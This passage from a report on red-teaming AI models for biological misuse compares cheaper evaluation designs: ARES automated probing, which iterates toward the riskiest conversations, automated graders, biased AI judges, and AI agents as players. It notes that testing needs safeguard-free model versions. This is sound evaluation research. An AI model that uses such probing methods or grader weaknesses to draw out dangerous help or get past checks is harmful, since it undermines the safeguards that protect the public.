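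A relay, in which each specialist finishes one part of the plan and the organisers pass it to the next, might be a reasonable compromise. Each specialist has to build on the earlier work, including its mistakes. The specialists do not need to be free in the same week, and the organisers can see whether the whole plan works. But an engineer who finds a problem cannot ask the biologist to change an earlier step, so a relay would probably show less than a real team could do.

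### AI-written probes

Faculty worked with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio to build a tool called ARES (Automated Red Teaming Emulation System) to give experts many more conversations to examine. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund paid for the project.

An expert chooses a topic. ARES then writes a batch of opening questions, simulates a user in conversations with the model under test, and scores each conversation for qualities such as accuracy, detail and how readily the model helps. It bases the next batch on the questions that led to the riskiest conversations. Experts can sort the results by score and take over a conversation at any point.

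Seven biologists from SecureBio tried ARES on two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, and also held sessions in an ordinary chat window. The order varied so that practice would not favour either method. With ARES, they generated hundreds of conversations, 40 per run. By hand, they managed a median of five per session, although some ran to 50 messages.

The risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but not all the differences were statistically significant. The most consistent difference was in willingness, which rose significantly for both models. Volume alone should raise the scores somewhat, since a person who sees hundreds of conversations is more likely to find a bad one. Clarke acknowledges that the experimental setup could also have affected the scores. Faculty offers ARES to other testers and has an interest in its success, so a larger independent trial would be useful.

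ARES saves experts the work of writing questions but gives them far more to read. At five minutes each, 200 conversations would take almost 17 hours to read, and some experts get only ten. They therefore have to rely on the automatic scores to choose what to read, and the biologists' trust in those scores was mixed. The biologists also found working by hand better for creative or finely detailed exploration.

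The feedback between batches helps to find problems but makes it hard to measure how common they are. ARES looks for more questions like those that worked, so the share of dangerous conversations is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would have one. To compare two models, organisers could save one set of opening questions and use it on both.

Clarke says testers still need to find out whether ARES works on models with strong safeguards. A joint exercise would also be difficult to score, because the published criteria apply to a single conversation, and the danger in a joint plan may come from combining a harmless-looking conversation about biology with another about transport.

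### Automated graders

Automated graders could save even more expert time, because scoring takes so much of it. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one that RAND built to judge AI-written instructions for common laboratory techniques. The researchers used it to assess 11 models. In preliminary checks, it scored answers about as well as human experts did, but the researchers said only a more rigorous study could settle how accurate it was.

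*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, gives the clearest figures on savings. The AI model GPT-4.1 graded 48 biology answers in 16 seconds for $0.16, while each human grader took about four hours and cost $240. On average, GPT-4.1's scores differed from those of experts by 12% of the scale, compared with 19% for the human graders. The gap between 12% and 19% was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for variation between individual graders.

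However, the human graders had taken no more than introductory college biology. In a red-team exercise, an automated grader would replace subject-matter experts, whose scores Dev and colleagues treated as correct. The 48 answers also came from Mistral-7B, a small, now old model whose mistakes may be easier to spot than those in a polished plan from 2026. Dev and colleagues advise test developers to check their graders against experts before using them.

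An average error of 12% is large for an uplift study, because Gupta and colleagues counted a difference of 10% of the scale as material. Random errors largely cancel out over 40 or 50 plans, but a consistent tendency to overrate one group's plans does not.

The UK AI Security Institute found that an automated grader consistently overrated answers it had called feasible. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a test in which models wrote instructions for genetically modifying petunias. The grader scored each answer ten times, and the researchers used the median score. When experts checked a small sample of the answers the grader had called feasible, they lowered the scores of more than 70%.

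The experts and the grader used the same rubric, but the grader was more lenient about a rule that answers must name a particular component. Scoring each answer ten times could not correct this, because the grader tended to make the same mistake each time. The researchers could rewrite the rule, but they found that little of the work on improving one rubric carried over to the next task.

Automated graders can also be too harsh. Pencharz and colleagues note that a grader will give a low score to a valid method that the rubric does not list. In a joint exercise, this could hide the most interesting plans, in which specialists from two fields find a solution that neither group of rubric writers expected. The institute's test used models from late 2024. Newer graders probably follow rules better, but they still depend on what the rubric writers thought to include.

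### Sharing the scoring between AI and experts

A hybrid in which an AI model scores every plan and experts rescore a sample could avoid some of these problems. The Amazon study had about 709 plans and at least four expert ratings for each, or roughly 2,840 in total. If experts rescored a random 20%, they would give about 570 ratings on 142 plans. At an hour per rating, the fees would fall from about $425,000 to $85,000. The busiest panel, working five hours a week, would finish in two and a half weeks instead of twelve.

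The full saving would not come straight away. Gupta and colleagues warn that organisers would need to calibrate such a system carefully against scores given entirely by people. If experts scored every plan in the first exercise and 20% in later ones, they would give 40% fewer ratings over two exercises and 60% fewer over four. Organisers would have to calibrate again if they changed the grader, or if new plans were much better than any it had scored before.

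A random sample is a good way to measure the grader's average error. If the gap between the AI and expert scores for a plan was typically 1.5 points away from its average, a sample of 142 plans would measure that average to within about a quarter of a point. This is precise enough to correct a comparison between two groups, provided the organisers measure the error in each group separately.

But a random sample is a poor way to find a few dangerous plans. The table shows how often it would miss all of them.

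| Dangerous plans among the 709 | Chance that a random 20% includes none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

Even when the sample includes a dangerous plan, it usually misses others. If five of the 709 plans were dangerous, experts would read one of them on average and leave four unread. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would have to read about 45% of the plans, which would use up almost a third of the saving.

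Experts would do better to read the plans that the AI grader scores highest and a random sample of the rest. For the same amount of work, they could read the top 71 plans and 71 of the other 638. If the grader put four of the five dangerous plans in the top 71, the experts would see all four. They would have only an 11% chance of seeing the fifth, so this method still depends on the grader seldom underrating a dangerous plan.

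The random part of the sample is worth keeping because it can include good answers that the grader wrongly rejected. The UK institute's experts checked only answers that the grader had called feasible, so the only errors they could find were answers it had wrongly accepted.

### Bias in AI judges

An AI judge can agree well with experts about which answer is better and still give a misleading measure of how much better it is. For EuroExec, the test of European business decisions described earlier, Arnal and colleagues used DeepSeek v4-Pro to score the same answers as the human experts. Its agreement with individual experts was between 0.47 and 0.51, where 1 means identical rankings. Two experts agreed with each other less, at 0.34 to 0.43.

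The AI judge's scores were too extreme, so its high agreement may not mean that it is better than one expert. The experts gave the best model an average of 4.14 out of 5 and the worst 3.04, while DeepSeek gave them 4.54 and 2.72. The gap between best and worst was 1.1 points for the experts and 1.8 for DeepSeek. Arnal and colleagues argue that these exaggerated differences helped to produce the high agreement.

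DeepSeek ranked all six models in the same order as the experts, so a judge like it could help organisers choose which model to test further. It would be less suitable for a decision that depends on a threshold, because DeepSeek exaggerated differences. In the Amazon study, a difference had to reach one point on an 11-point scale to count as material. A judge that exaggerated as much as DeepSeek did would turn a real gain of 0.7 points into about 1.2, which would pass that threshold. Arnal and colleagues tested only one judge, and others may exaggerate less.

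AI judges may also favour their own writing. Dev and colleagues list this among the known biases of AI graders, and Arnal and colleagues cite earlier research that found it.

That preference is especially harmful in an uplift study, because one group writes its plans with AI and the other does not. A grader that added half a point to every AI-assisted plan would create half of a material effect even if the model had given no useful help. The Amazon study's facilitators removed phrases that mention AI, but doing so would not remove the style.

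Arnal and colleagues used a judge model that was not among those being tested. That prevents a model from scoring its own answers, but models from different companies may still give higher scores to the same kinds of writing. Organisers could test for this by collecting pairs of plans, one AI-assisted and one not, that experts consider equally good. If the judge consistently scored the AI-assisted plans higher, organisers could correct its scores or use a different judge.

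### AI agents as players

The largest saving would come from replacing the human players as well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark for AI research, shows how large the saving could be. It gave people and models eight research problems to solve by designing experiments and learning from the results. A separate AI agent wrote everyone's code, so the test measured judgement more than programming.

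An attempt by a human expert cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour. An attempt by Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, cost $282, about a thirtieth as much. Each model made 48 attempts, six at every problem. At those prices, 48 attempts would cost about $13,500 for Opus 5.5 and $438,000 for experts.

AI attempts were cheap to repeat, but the estimate was still imprecise. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that the best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Most of the uncertainty came from differences between the eight problems, so further attempts at the same problems would do little to reduce it. A red-team exercise with a single scenario would have the same limitation, however many AI agents attempted it.

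The problems were also easier to work on than a misuse plan, because the models could check their score after each experiment, while a team planning an attack gets no running score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the problems, the advantage of another model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four problems were too few for a statistically significant result. Models still fall short on work with less convenient feedback. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65% on average on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do. A later test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

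The more basic limitation is that these cheap runs measure the model alone, while most misuse exercises are meant to measure what a person could do with its help. That person has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and decide what to do next. In the study with 57 novices, models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. An exercise with AI players could therefore overestimate the danger from novices.

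It could also underestimate the danger from experts. The biologists who tried ARES still found manual work better for some kinds of exploration, and a specialist may know practical details that no model has learned. The size and direction of the error depend on who the adversary is.

AI players also rule out a normal control group, in which people do the task without the model, because taking away the model would take away the player. Organisers could use a weaker model for comparison, but that would show only how the two models differ.

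Refusals are another practical problem. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight *TasteVal* problems, and models would probably refuse much more often in a scenario about an attack. Organisers would need a version of the model without safeguards, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do.

AI players are a better fit when the adversary is itself an AI agent, or when a person would hand over nearly all of the work to one. For example, an exercise could test whether an agent can break into a simulated power company's network unaided. An expert on power stations would still have to judge what the agent could do with that access.

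### Which decisions can each design support?

Screening means choosing which models or fields need a fuller test. A false alarm wastes money and time, but a missed danger may never be examined again, so it is safer to combine two cheap designs that fail in different ways. For example, expert probing could be paired with separate tests of each step.

To track change, organisers need to run the test the same way each time. A biased grader can still show a trend if its bias stays the same, but one that exaggerates will make the change look too large.

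Ruling out a risk is the hardest use of a test, because the test must be very likely to find a danger that exists. Benchmarks could sometimes rule out a risk when models were weak, but leading models now outscore experts on many of them.

| Design | Screening | Tracking change | Ruling out a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day discussion | Yes, mainly for choosing scenarios | No, because it measures opinions | No |
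| Short expert probing | Yes, if it finds a dangerous answer | Poor, because each expert asks different questions | No |
| Novice trial with test questions | Yes | Yes, with new participants and unpublished questions | No, because practical work may differ |
| Two models compared on one task | Yes, if the older model has had a full exercise | Yes | No, because everyone has AI |
| Separate tests of each step | Yes | Yes, for each step | Only if nearly everyone fails one step |
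| AI-written probes | Yes | Yes, with the same opening questions | No |
| AI grader with expert checks | Yes | Yes, with the same grader and rubric | Only if experts also read many low-scoring plans from a large enough trial |
| AI agents as players | Yes | Yes, for the model alone | No, if the adversary is a person |
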